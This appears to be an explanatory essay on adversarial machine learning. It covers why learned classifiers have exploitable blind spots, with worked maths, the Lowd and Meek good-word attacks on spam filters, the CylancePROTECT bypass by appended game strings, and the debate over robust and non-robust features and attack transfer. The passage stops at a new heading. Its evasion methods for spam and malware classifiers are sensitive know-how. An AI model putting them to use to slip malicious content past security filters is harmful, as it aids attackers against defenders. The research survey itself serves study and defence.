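# Why learned classifiers have blind spots, and when that makes learning the wrong tool

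## What a classifier learns from its training data

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail. Programmers sometimes write such a rule by hand. More often they label a set of examples with the correct classes and use a training procedure to find a rule that fits them. The result is a learned classifier. Many learned classifiers are very accurate on ordinary test data, which resembles their training examples, but still have blind spots, meaning sets of inputs that they misclassify. A rare blind spot does little harm in most uses, but people who gain from getting an input past the classifier will look for one.

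Such attacks are the subject of adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the field by attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. This definition implies that the weakness comes from how these systems acquire their rules, so programmers can't patch it like an ordinary bug. Whether that is true depends first on what training does, but if it is, learning may be the wrong tool for some security tasks.

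### Fitting a rule to a sample

Training starts from n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an input and y its class. The theory assumes that all of them come at random from one fixed source, the training distribution D, which nobody knows except through the examples. A loss function ℓ scores each answer; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The developer chooses a family of candidate rules, for instance every setting of the weights in a neural network of a given shape, and the training procedure searches that family for a rule f with a low average loss on the sample:

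(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The developer wants a low expected loss, which is the average loss over all inputs D could supply, weighted by probability. A low average loss on the sample does not prove that the expected loss is low. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) point out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a lookup table of the training examples has zero loss on them but will not generalise to anything new. Developers therefore hold back some examples as a test set and measure accuracy on those. They must still assume what Barreno and colleagues call stationarity, meaning that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data.

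*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes what learning theory guarantees under this assumption. In the standard framework, "probably approximately correct" learning, enough examples ensure with probability at least 1 − δ that the learned rule's expected loss is within a small margin of the best that any rule in the family can achieve. This guarantee concerns an average over D, and test accuracy estimates the same average. *SoK* observes that the rule can therefore be badly wrong in regions where D has little probability while its measured accuracy stays high. In the extreme case, it could score 100% and still misclassify many inputs that have zero probability.

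A test set can easily miss such a region. Suppose a classifier errs on a set of inputs that D produces once in a million draws. A test set of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of containing even one of them, and one would lower measured accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. But an attacker who knows one of these inputs can submit it every time, and the same classifier then has a 100% error rate on that attacker's traffic.

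Ordinary change also breaks the same-distribution assumption. A new camera or a new advertising style shifts the inputs and lowers accuracy, but nobody chose the shift to exploit the classifier's errors. In the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) cautions that a robustness guarantee may require a threat model (a description of what the attacker can do), and that natural shift does not imply one.

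### Learning as compression

We can also describe training using information theory, which makes it clearer where the rule comes from. Suppose a sender must transmit the labels of 1,000 emails, half of them spam, to a receiver who already has the emails. At one bit per label, this takes 1,000 bits. But if the sender notices that the rule "spam if it contains *winner*" is wrong for only 20 of the emails, the sender can transmit just the rule and a list of those exceptions.

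Naming one email out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so naming twenty takes about 200. The order of the list doesn't matter, and twenty items have 20! possible orders, so we can subtract log₂ 20! ≈ 61 bits, which leaves roughly 140 for the exceptions. Picking one word from a dictionary of 50,000 takes another 16 bits, and stating how many exceptions there are takes about 10. The total is around 165 bits, a sixth of the original message.

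The message is shorter only because the sample contains a regularity. If coin flips had decided the labels, the best-matching word in the dictionary might still agree with 570 of them, but listing the 430 exceptions would take about 980 bits, and adding the word and the count would make the message longer than the plain one. The rule also gives an answer for every email that anyone could write, including spam that avoids "winner" and a sincere note from a prize committee, but its answers for emails outside the thousand had no effect on the message's length.

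Statisticians call this scheme a two-part code. The minimum description length principle recommends the rule that makes the sum of the two parts smallest:

length of the rule + length of the labels, given the rule

For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the second part is the sum of −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) over the examples. Blier and Ollivier (2018) note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that this sum is the cross-entropy loss, which developers usually minimise when they train a classifying network. The first part is a problem because a network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to send. That is about 200 times as many bits as it takes to send the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, without a model.

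Blier and Ollivier avoided this problem with a method that never sends the weights. Sender and receiver start from the same untrained network. The sender transmits a first batch of labels uncompressed, both sides train on it, and the sender uses the partly trained network's predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits. Both sides then retrain, and the process repeats until all the labels are sent. This method shrank the CIFAR-10 labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300, and the labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, from 199,000 bits to 4,100. The networks classified 93.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 99.5% of MNIST test images correctly, so large networks do find real regularity despite their millions of weights.

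Compression is only an approximate description of learning. Blier and Ollivier cite earlier work showing that image networks can reach 100% accuracy on a training set with random labels, which no code can shorten. A network that does this has memorised its sample. Networks trained on real data may both compress and memorise, and researchers still dispute how much compression has to do with success on new data. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how many more bits the batch-by-batch code needs than encoding all the labels with the finished network. This excess correlated with the generalisation error on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, with correlations above 0.9. That is good evidence of a link but weaker evidence of a cause, and Yang and colleagues say researchers debate whether reasoning from simplicity holds for networks with far more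 weights than examples.

The outcome matters little for the question of blind spots, because somebody, or some procedure, chose the one-word filter, the memorising network and the lookup table each for its fit to a sample. The compression picture also suggests that a rule will use whatever patterns shorten the description of the labels. The word "winner" does so whether or not it has anything to do with what makes an email spam.

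### How much the sample leaves open

A black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such images, a number with 309 digits. For colour images of the same size, at 24 bits per pixel, there are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶. A training set of 50,000 images contains fewer than 2¹⁶ of these possibilities, and its labels do not directly determine what a classifier outputs on the rest.

The number of unseen inputs is not enough by itself to make a classifier fail. Nearly all of the unseen images in this comparison are random static, with no true class for a classifier to miss. The CIFAR-10 network above also classified more than nine in ten test images correctly, though none of them were in its training set. The errors that matter are those on unseen inputs that have a clear class and that an attacker can produce.

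Two well-known descriptions of classifiers' blind spots place the errors where natural data are thin. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) likens learned classifiers to a Potemkin village, a sham front, because they work on naturally occurring data but fail at points of low probability. *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes "gaps" in the input space, which attackers reach by adding artefacts that natural images lack. Both are interpretations, and the errors that different networks share suggest a competing one.

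### Evasion, poisoning and the measures of robustness

An attacker can target the inputs a classifier receives after training or the data it is trained on. Evasion means altering inputs to find one that the trained classifier gets wrong, as when a spammer misspells "winner" to get past a filter. Poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the classifier learns a rule that suits the attacker. A spammer could do this by arranging for the filter's owner to collect hundreds of harmless emails containing "winner", all labelled legitimate.

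Most research on evasion concerns adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose so that the classifier errs while the true class stays the same. To keep the true class the same, researchers limit the size of the change. For an input x of class y, the attacker looks for an alteration r such that

f(x + r) ≠ y and ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the alteration in a stated norm, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance, while the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Such budgets suit images better than security data. As Biggio and Roli (2017) explain in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, an attacker who alters malware has to keep it working, and may do that by inserting any amount of code that never runs.

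Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the strongest attack tried within the budget. A better attack might lower that share, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. Robust accuracy is also still an average over test inputs drawn from D, with each input replaced by the worst one within ε of it. A worst-case guarantee instead bounds error or cost for every input, whoever chose it.

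The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which attacks the classifier during training and adds the altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. This raises accuracy on attacked inputs but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered ones somewhat. The classifier still learns a rule that fits a sample, although the sample now includes inputs that an attacker would have chosen.

### Where the question came from

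In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked whether adding machine learning to a system introduces vulnerability. Their example was an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic and classifies each event as normal or as an intrusion. They grouped possible attacks in three ways. First, causative attacks work through the training data, while exploratory attacks leave training alone. Biggio and Roli treat these terms as equivalent to poisoning and evasion. Second, an attack can target one particular intrusion or any that will get through. Third, it can let intrusions through, or cause so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the operators switch the detector off.

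Barreno and colleagues also described a trade-off that recurs in later work. Building more into a learner in advance limits how freely it can adapt to data, but relying more on data gives an adversary more influence over it. They had little experimental evidence for this at the time, and they called their own section on defences speculative. Attacks were already known, as researchers had been tricking spam filters since 2004.

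The experiment that made the subject famous came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong class of their choosing, they searched for the smallest alteration r that would make the network assign x + r to that class. The exact problem is hard, so they used an approximate optimisation method. It succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. (Vassilev and colleagues credit Battista Biggio and colleagues with finding a similar method independently in the same year.)

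On MNIST, a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units had a test error of 1.64%. Deliberate alterations averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors. The errors therefore lay close to the images in particular directions, where a random search would almost never have found them. Simple linear classifiers failed in the same way, so depth was not the cause.

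The more important finding here is that different networks share errors. Szegedy and colleagues tested the altered images on networks other than the ones they had attacked. Images made to fool a network with 200 units per layer also fooled one with 100 units per layer 20% of the time. The rate was under 7% in the opposite direction and ranged from 2% to 87% across all pairs of models. They also split MNIST into two halves of 30,000 images, trained networks on each half separately, and found that a relatively large fraction of the altered images made for a network trained on one half also fooled networks trained on the other. They concluded that networks have "intrinsic blind spots, whose structure is connected to the data distribution", though the connection was not obvious.

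This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that blind spots are only gaps, places where the training sample did not determine the rule. Two networks trained on different samples should fill such gaps differently and make errors in different places. Errors that recur across samples suggest a common source, either patterns that both halves of the data contain or tendencies shared by models of this type. Szegedy and colleagues leaned towards the gap explanation, and described low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. The two explanations imply different remedies, because more varied data might fill a gap but would only reinforce a pattern that actually predicts the class.

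### The argument in premises

The case against learning in hostile settings combines several claims, which stand or fall on different evidence:

1. Training selects a rule for its fit to a finite sample.
2. The rule uses whatever patterns predict the class in that sample, including some that an attacker can imitate or remove without changing the true class.
3. The rule has limited room for these patterns. It packs some of them together and ignores other information, so that inputs which differ in ways that matter can receive the same answer.
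4. On inputs unlike the sample, the evidence does not settle the rule's answers, and test accuracy does not reveal the errors.
5. Errors also lie close to almost every ordinary input, and an attacker can find them at an acceptable cost.
6. Where attackers can write to the training data, they can influence which patterns the rule uses.
7. A fixed rule that does the same job would lack these weaknesses or have them to a smaller degree.

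A learned classifier enlarges a system's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can influence the system's behaviour. A fixed rule is the better choice when someone profits from the classifier's errors and the worst case matters more than the average.

The first premise is true by definition. Imitable patterns, crowded representations, unfamiliar inputs, nearby errors and writable data each give an attacker a separate way to defeat a classifier, so any one of them enlarges the attack surface. A classifier that is safe from one may still be vulnerable to another.

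Learning is the wrong tool only if an alternative would do better, and no study of learned classifiers alone can establish that. The same misspelling would defeat the "winner" rule if a programmer had written it by hand. There may also be no good fixed rule to use instead. Barreno and colleagues recount that researchers turned to learning for intrusion detection because the rules experts had written often missed new kinds of intrusion.

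## Learned patterns that an attacker can imitate

If a classifier relies on a pattern, an attacker who can produce that pattern can use it to mislead the classifier. For example, if the word "meeting" appears mostly in legitimate email, a filter that fits its sample well will count the word as evidence that a message is legitimate, and a spammer can add the word to spam. This works even if there were no mistakes in the training data or the fitting. The word did predict legitimate email in the sample, but it predicts less once spammers know to use it.

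### Words typical of legitimate email

Statistical spam filters show the mechanism in its simplest form. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular type in the early 2000s, gives each word the weight

log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

A naive Bayes spam filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. It is called "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class. If a word appears in one spam message in 1,000 and one legitimate message in 50, its weight is log(0.001/0.02), or about −3. Adding that word lowers the total whatever else the message contains.

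Researchers call padding spam with such words a good word attack. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which computes the same kind of weighted sum but chooses the weights to separate the two classes directly. Lowd and Meek then counted the words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

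A spammer who can't test messages against the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Common English words helped, but it took at least 845 of them. The best guesses came from ranking words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in public collections of spam. With this ranking, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes, using 1987 Reuters news as the ordinary English, and 149 were enough against maximum entropy, using 1992 posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Lowd and Meek point out that the ranking is very similar to the calculation naive Bayes uses to set its weights. In effect, the spammer trains roughly the same filter on public text.

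A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and replaces its words with those of a spam message, one at a time, until the filter blocks it. Because that message is barely over the threshold, the spammer can add a single dictionary word and resend it to learn whether the filter counts the word as good. With about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages, the number of words needed fell to 59 for naive Bayes and 20 for maximum entropy. With a longer search of 60,000 to 70,000 messages, which also found the strongest good words, it fell to 29 and 9.

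The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but it was much easier to beat with test messages because it put very large weights on a few features. The strongest feature supplied 63% of the score change needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for the strongest feature in naive Bayes. Training the filter to use smaller weights raised the number of words an attacker needed by 60% to 100%, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that shrinking the weights further would reduce accuracy.

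Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. When they added up to 100 good words to each spam message, the amount of spam blocked fell by between 63% and 87% for naive Bayes and by over 99% for maximum entropy. After they retrained both filters on correctly labelled padded messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The test was preliminary, and the defence depends on the filter's owner retraining it faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is possible.

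A hand-written list of trusted words would be vulnerable to the same attack, but learning made the problem worse. The filters had nearly 290,000 features, far too many for anyone to check which were easy to imitate. Anyone with similar data could also work out roughly which features to imitate, whereas a hand-written list might be kept secret.

### Text from a video game

A similar attack worked fourteen years later on CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that extracts features from a file and uses a learned model to score how dangerous it looks. In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced that an attacker could get malware past CylancePROTECT by appending text strings from a popular video game. The attacker doesn't have to rewrite the malware, and it still works.

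TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers saying the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. They attributed this to the model's heavy reliance on strings and its "strong bias for this specific game". CERT/CC, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, said the reported success rate was about 85%, but 50% in Cylance's own tests. It judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

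BlackBerry (2019), the product's owner, disputed that the bypass was universal. It said the technique defeated only one of several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. It also said it had already fixed the scoring done on its servers and would update customers' machines within days. In September, an update to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) stated that the bypass still worked on the home edition. A lower success rate would make little difference, because even at 50% an attacker whose first file fails can try another.

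In both cases the attacker imitated something that was very easy to add. A spammer can easily add "meeting" or leave out "winner", but can't easily leave out the product. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between patterns that are easy to change and patterns that are hard to change. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy on a fixed distribution rewards sensitivity to every predictive correlation, including those that break when conditions change. It proposes relying on the causes of the class, which remain predictive when someone intervenes on other variables. That is hard to apply to spam, since a filter has only the message to work from, and nearly everything in a message is an effect of the sender's purpose.

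### How small changes add up

Single words can carry a lot of weight in a spam filter, but single pixels rarely do in an image classifier. An attacker can still imitate a class by changing many pixels slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derives this for a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum, as the spam filters do, and decides by its sign:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

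Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. An alteration r changes the score by Σ wᵢrᵢ. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score then falls by

ε · Σ |wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of coordinates. Adding coordinates leaves the largest change to any one of them at ε, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n.

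Random noise is much weaker because most of its effects cancel. If a coin flip decides whether each coordinate goes up or down by ε, and all the weights have size m, the score typically changes by ε · m · √n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a deliberate perturbation changes the score √784 = 28 times as much as random noise typically does. This helps explain why random noise caused no errors in the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues.

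*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tests the idea on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier gets 1.6% of ordinary images wrong, and 99% of images altered with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. People can still read the altered digits. The alteration is the pattern of the weights' signs, and it does not look to them like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

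The same method works on neural networks if the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. One such step with ε = 0.25 made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST images. The paper concludes that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Later evidence complicates this explanation, since other attacks succeed where the linear approximation fails, and less linear networks have not been more robust.

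The number of coordinates, n, can't be the whole explanation even for linear classifiers, because the scores of ordinary inputs also grow with n if every coordinate carries some evidence. Suppose all the weights equal m and each coordinate favours the correct class by η on average. An ordinary input then has an average score of η · m · n in favour of its class, and the attack subtracts ε · m · n. The average changes sign once ε exceeds η, however large n is. A large n lets a classifier be very accurate even when η is tiny, because the summed evidence can be reliable when each coordinate's evidence is so weak that an unnoticeable change can reverse it.

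### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved a theorem about this situation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). In their model, the class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features. Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

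With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The average then has mean −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The shift is small compared with each feature's ordinary spread of 1, and far too small to flip the strong feature.

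One could hope for a cleverer classifier that uses the weak features and also resists the attack. The theorem rules this out. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker who can shift each feature by 2η or more,

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

For p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

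The factor of 19 comes from inputs that the classifier can't tell apart. After an attack, 95% of inputs have a strong feature that points to the true class and weak features that point to the other one. The same combination occurs naturally in the 5% of ordinary data where the strong feature is wrong. A classifier that follows the weak features here gets the natural inputs right and the attacked ones wrong, and one that follows the strong feature does the opposite. Since the attacked inputs are 19 times as common, each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points.

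Collecting more data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. But the bound depends on the setup Tsipras and colleagues chose, in which the only feature that survives the attack is wrong 5% of the time and the attacker can shift all the weak features at once. They also assume that a shifted input keeps its original class, even though its weak features now match the other class perfectly. This assumption makes sense for spam, since a padded advertisement is still an advertisement. For images, it relies on human judgement, and people may use a feature that is both robust and nearly always right. If such a feature exists, the theorem does not apply, though a standard classifier might still rely on the fragile features instead.

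A second theorem shows that ordinary training favors them in this model. When η is at least 4/√d (0.04 with 10,000 features) and p is at most 0.975, a support vector machine, which is a standard linear method, has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the same classifier an accuracy of p on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Training only on the pixels that correlated well with the class gave a robust classifier without adversarial training, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

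### Robust and non-robust features in real images

Whether photographs contain such weak but useful patterns is an empirical question. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero. With classes +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

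E[y · φ(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst alteration within the budget:

E[min over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of y · φ(x + r)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the class, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the class by making a change too small to alter the true class. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

The definition depends on both the data and how we measure change. Suppose two classes of images differ by 0.05 along some direction in which images of the same class vary by only 0.01. That difference separates the classes almost perfectly, but altering an image by 0.1 along the same direction, which people might not notice, can move it from one class to the other. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two bell-shaped classes and found that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances natural to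 the data and the norm used to limit the attacker. They call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people choose the norm.

Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. For each training image x, they picked a different image at random and gradually altered it until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to x. They then gave the altered image x's label. The altered image contains the features that the robust network uses to recognise x, while any other features come from the random starting image and are unrelated to the label.

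They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. The budgets are in the ℓ₂ norm.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
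| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the first set of rebuilt images gave some robustness, so the vulnerability doesn't come from the training procedure alone. But the new network was far less robust than the adversarially trained one it came from.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a wrong class, and altered the image within ε = 0.5 until a standard network assigned it to that class. They labelled the altered image with the wrong class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as cats labelled "deer". They trained new networks on this dataset and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

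When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It reached 87.9% on a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that they had reduced to nine broad classes. They also tried a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one, so that all the cats were labelled "deer". A network that relied on visible features would then learn consistently wrong answers and should do worse than guessing, but the new network still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 64.4% of the reduced ImageNet images correctly.

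In that last case, only the small alterations to the training images could have taught the new networks to classify ordinary photographs correctly. So some of the patterns that fool a classifier must also help identify deer in ordinary photographs. If the alterations had only exploited accidents of one network, the new networks would have learned nothing that worked on the test set.

Goh (2019) offered another explanation in *Robust Feature Leakage*, arguing that an attack can also leave faint traces of robust features in an image, and that a network can learn from these when labels are chosen at random. Goh estimated that such leakage could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the network's 88% accuracy. Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this for the random labels but note that the fixed rule guards against it. Under that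 rule, the robust features are already strongly associated with the wrong class, and a small alteration can't reverse that.

Another critic, Eric Wallace, objected in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the new network might just be copying the old one, since the old network's answers determined the labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment works with networks of different designs, so the new network isn't recovering the old one's weights. It is learning useful features from the old network, as they had claimed. Wallace's objection is about how the new network gets this information, and it doesn't explain why the information works on real photographs.

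### Adversarial examples without useful features

However, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to construct adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps that push the target network towards the wrong class, and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Nakkiran also designed each step to keep ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, classifying the image correctly. This steers the attack away from patterns that all the networks use and towards quirks of the target.

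On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the new attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as the usual one (99.6%). But when Nakkiran tried the images on a freshly trained network, the usual attack succeeded 52.1% of the time and the new one 0.8%. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with the fixed labelling rule, a network trained on the new kind of adversarial example got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on the usual kind.

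Even the second figure is well below the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Nakkiran's network, trained on the usual attack, followed the visible content of images more often (40.4%) than the hidden patterns, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' network followed the visible content only 16.2% of the time. The two experiments used different networks and budgets, so how strongly a network prefers non-robust features seems to depend on the set-up.

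Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern to exploit. It consists of all-black and all-white images with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of them. A simple linear rule can classify these images perfectly even if an attacker shifts every pixel by up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a network was trained on 10,000 of them until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a shift of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image, because its decision boundary had bent to fit the mislabelled examples. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

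Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain, and had never claimed that adversarial examples "cannot be bugs". This is a weaker claim than their title suggests, but the mislabelled datasets support it. Nakkiran's sharper criticism is that every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition, because for almost any robust feature, one can write down another function that agrees with it on all natural data and is easy to reverse elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition is too loose and rely on the experiments instead.

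More recent work has kept both explanations. *Ignition Phase* (2025), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, still attributes vulnerability primarily to over-reliance on non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes at least two weaknesses: the use of non-robust features, and a sharp loss landscape, where the loss changes abruptly around an input. It estimates how much an adversarial example relies on features of the data by testing whether the example also fools copies of the network trained from other random starting points.

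The distinction matters because it affects how much access an attacker needs. To exploit a quirk, an attacker has to study the particular classifier, either directly or through many queries. An attacker exploiting a useful pattern may need only similar data, as with the spammer who used old news articles.

### Other ways of learning from the same images

Ilyas and colleagues tested only supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful to other learning methods. They argued that a truly useful feature should be, because people use the same features for many purposes. Predicting labels was not enough evidence of usefulness for them, since even a meaningless mark can predict a label if the two always appear together.

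Li and colleagues compared supervised learning with three methods that train a network without labels. Contrastive learning trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise. They followed the earlier procedure to build one version of CIFAR-10 with robust features and another with non-robust features, and trained a network on each version with each method. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

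This ratio was at least 0.791 with every method for the robust images, but fell as low as 0.307 for the non-robust ones, although supervised learning still did well with them. Similarly, attacks transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

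They also questioned the robust dataset. Using AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, with ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, they measured a robust accuracy of 12.4% for one supervised network trained on robust images. When they tried all four methods on such images, the lowest robust accuracy was 0.23%. In the ℓ₂ norm with ε = 0.5, however, supervised training gave about 19%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. The original result therefore seems to hold for the kind of attack they used, but not much beyond it.

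These findings weaken the claim that non-robust features are simply in the data, because the patterns a network picks up also depend on the labels and the training method. They do less to weaken the case against learned classifiers. Those classifiers by definition learn from labels, so an attacker targeting one can still imitate a shortcut that works only for supervised learning. Li and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training across several methods, since an attack on one transfers poorly to the others.

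### Why attacks transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network often fool another, even when the two have no training images in common. An early explanation, given in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is that classifiers trained for the same task arrive at similar weights because they all generalise from the same kind of data. Changing an image in a direction that harms one classifier therefore harms the others too. A test in the paper compared a deep network's mistakes on altered digits with those of a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear type of classifier, the figure was 54.3%.

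Ilyas and colleagues give a similar explanation but place the cause in the data. They argue that separate samples contain the same fragile patterns, so networks trained on them tend to use the same ones. To check this, they trained five network designs on the mislabelled images made with the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from those images were also the most easily fooled by attacks made for the original network. Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran's result adds to the evidence, since the adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing also failed to transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead traces the problem to features that overlap inside the network.

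Because attacks can transfer between models, an attacker may not need any access to the target. The attacker may only have to train a substitute on similar data, find inputs that fool it, and submit those to the target. Choosing the features by hand may not prevent this. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) concludes that engineered features provide no defence against attacks transferred from neural networks.

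*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarial training, which discourages the use of fragile patterns, can make classifiers more alike in the patterns they still use. The paper compared which regions of an input different classifiers were most sensitive to. Between ordinary classifiers, and between ordinary and adversarially trained ones, the similarity was near zero and attacks transferred weakly. Among adversarially trained classifiers, the similarity was consistently positive, even across different designs, and attacks transferred better. Plain projected gradient descent transferred about as well among these classifiers as a method designed specifically for transfer.

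The weak transfer between ordinary classifiers is some evidence against the theory that they share the same fragile patterns, though transfer rates have varied widely between studies. One possible explanation is that ordinary classifiers can rely on many different fragile patterns, while adversarially trained ones have few available and so end up relying on the same ones. Several adversarially trained classifiers may therefore protect a defender little more than one would, because an input that gets past the first is more likely to get past the rest.

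## What a network packs together and what it ignores

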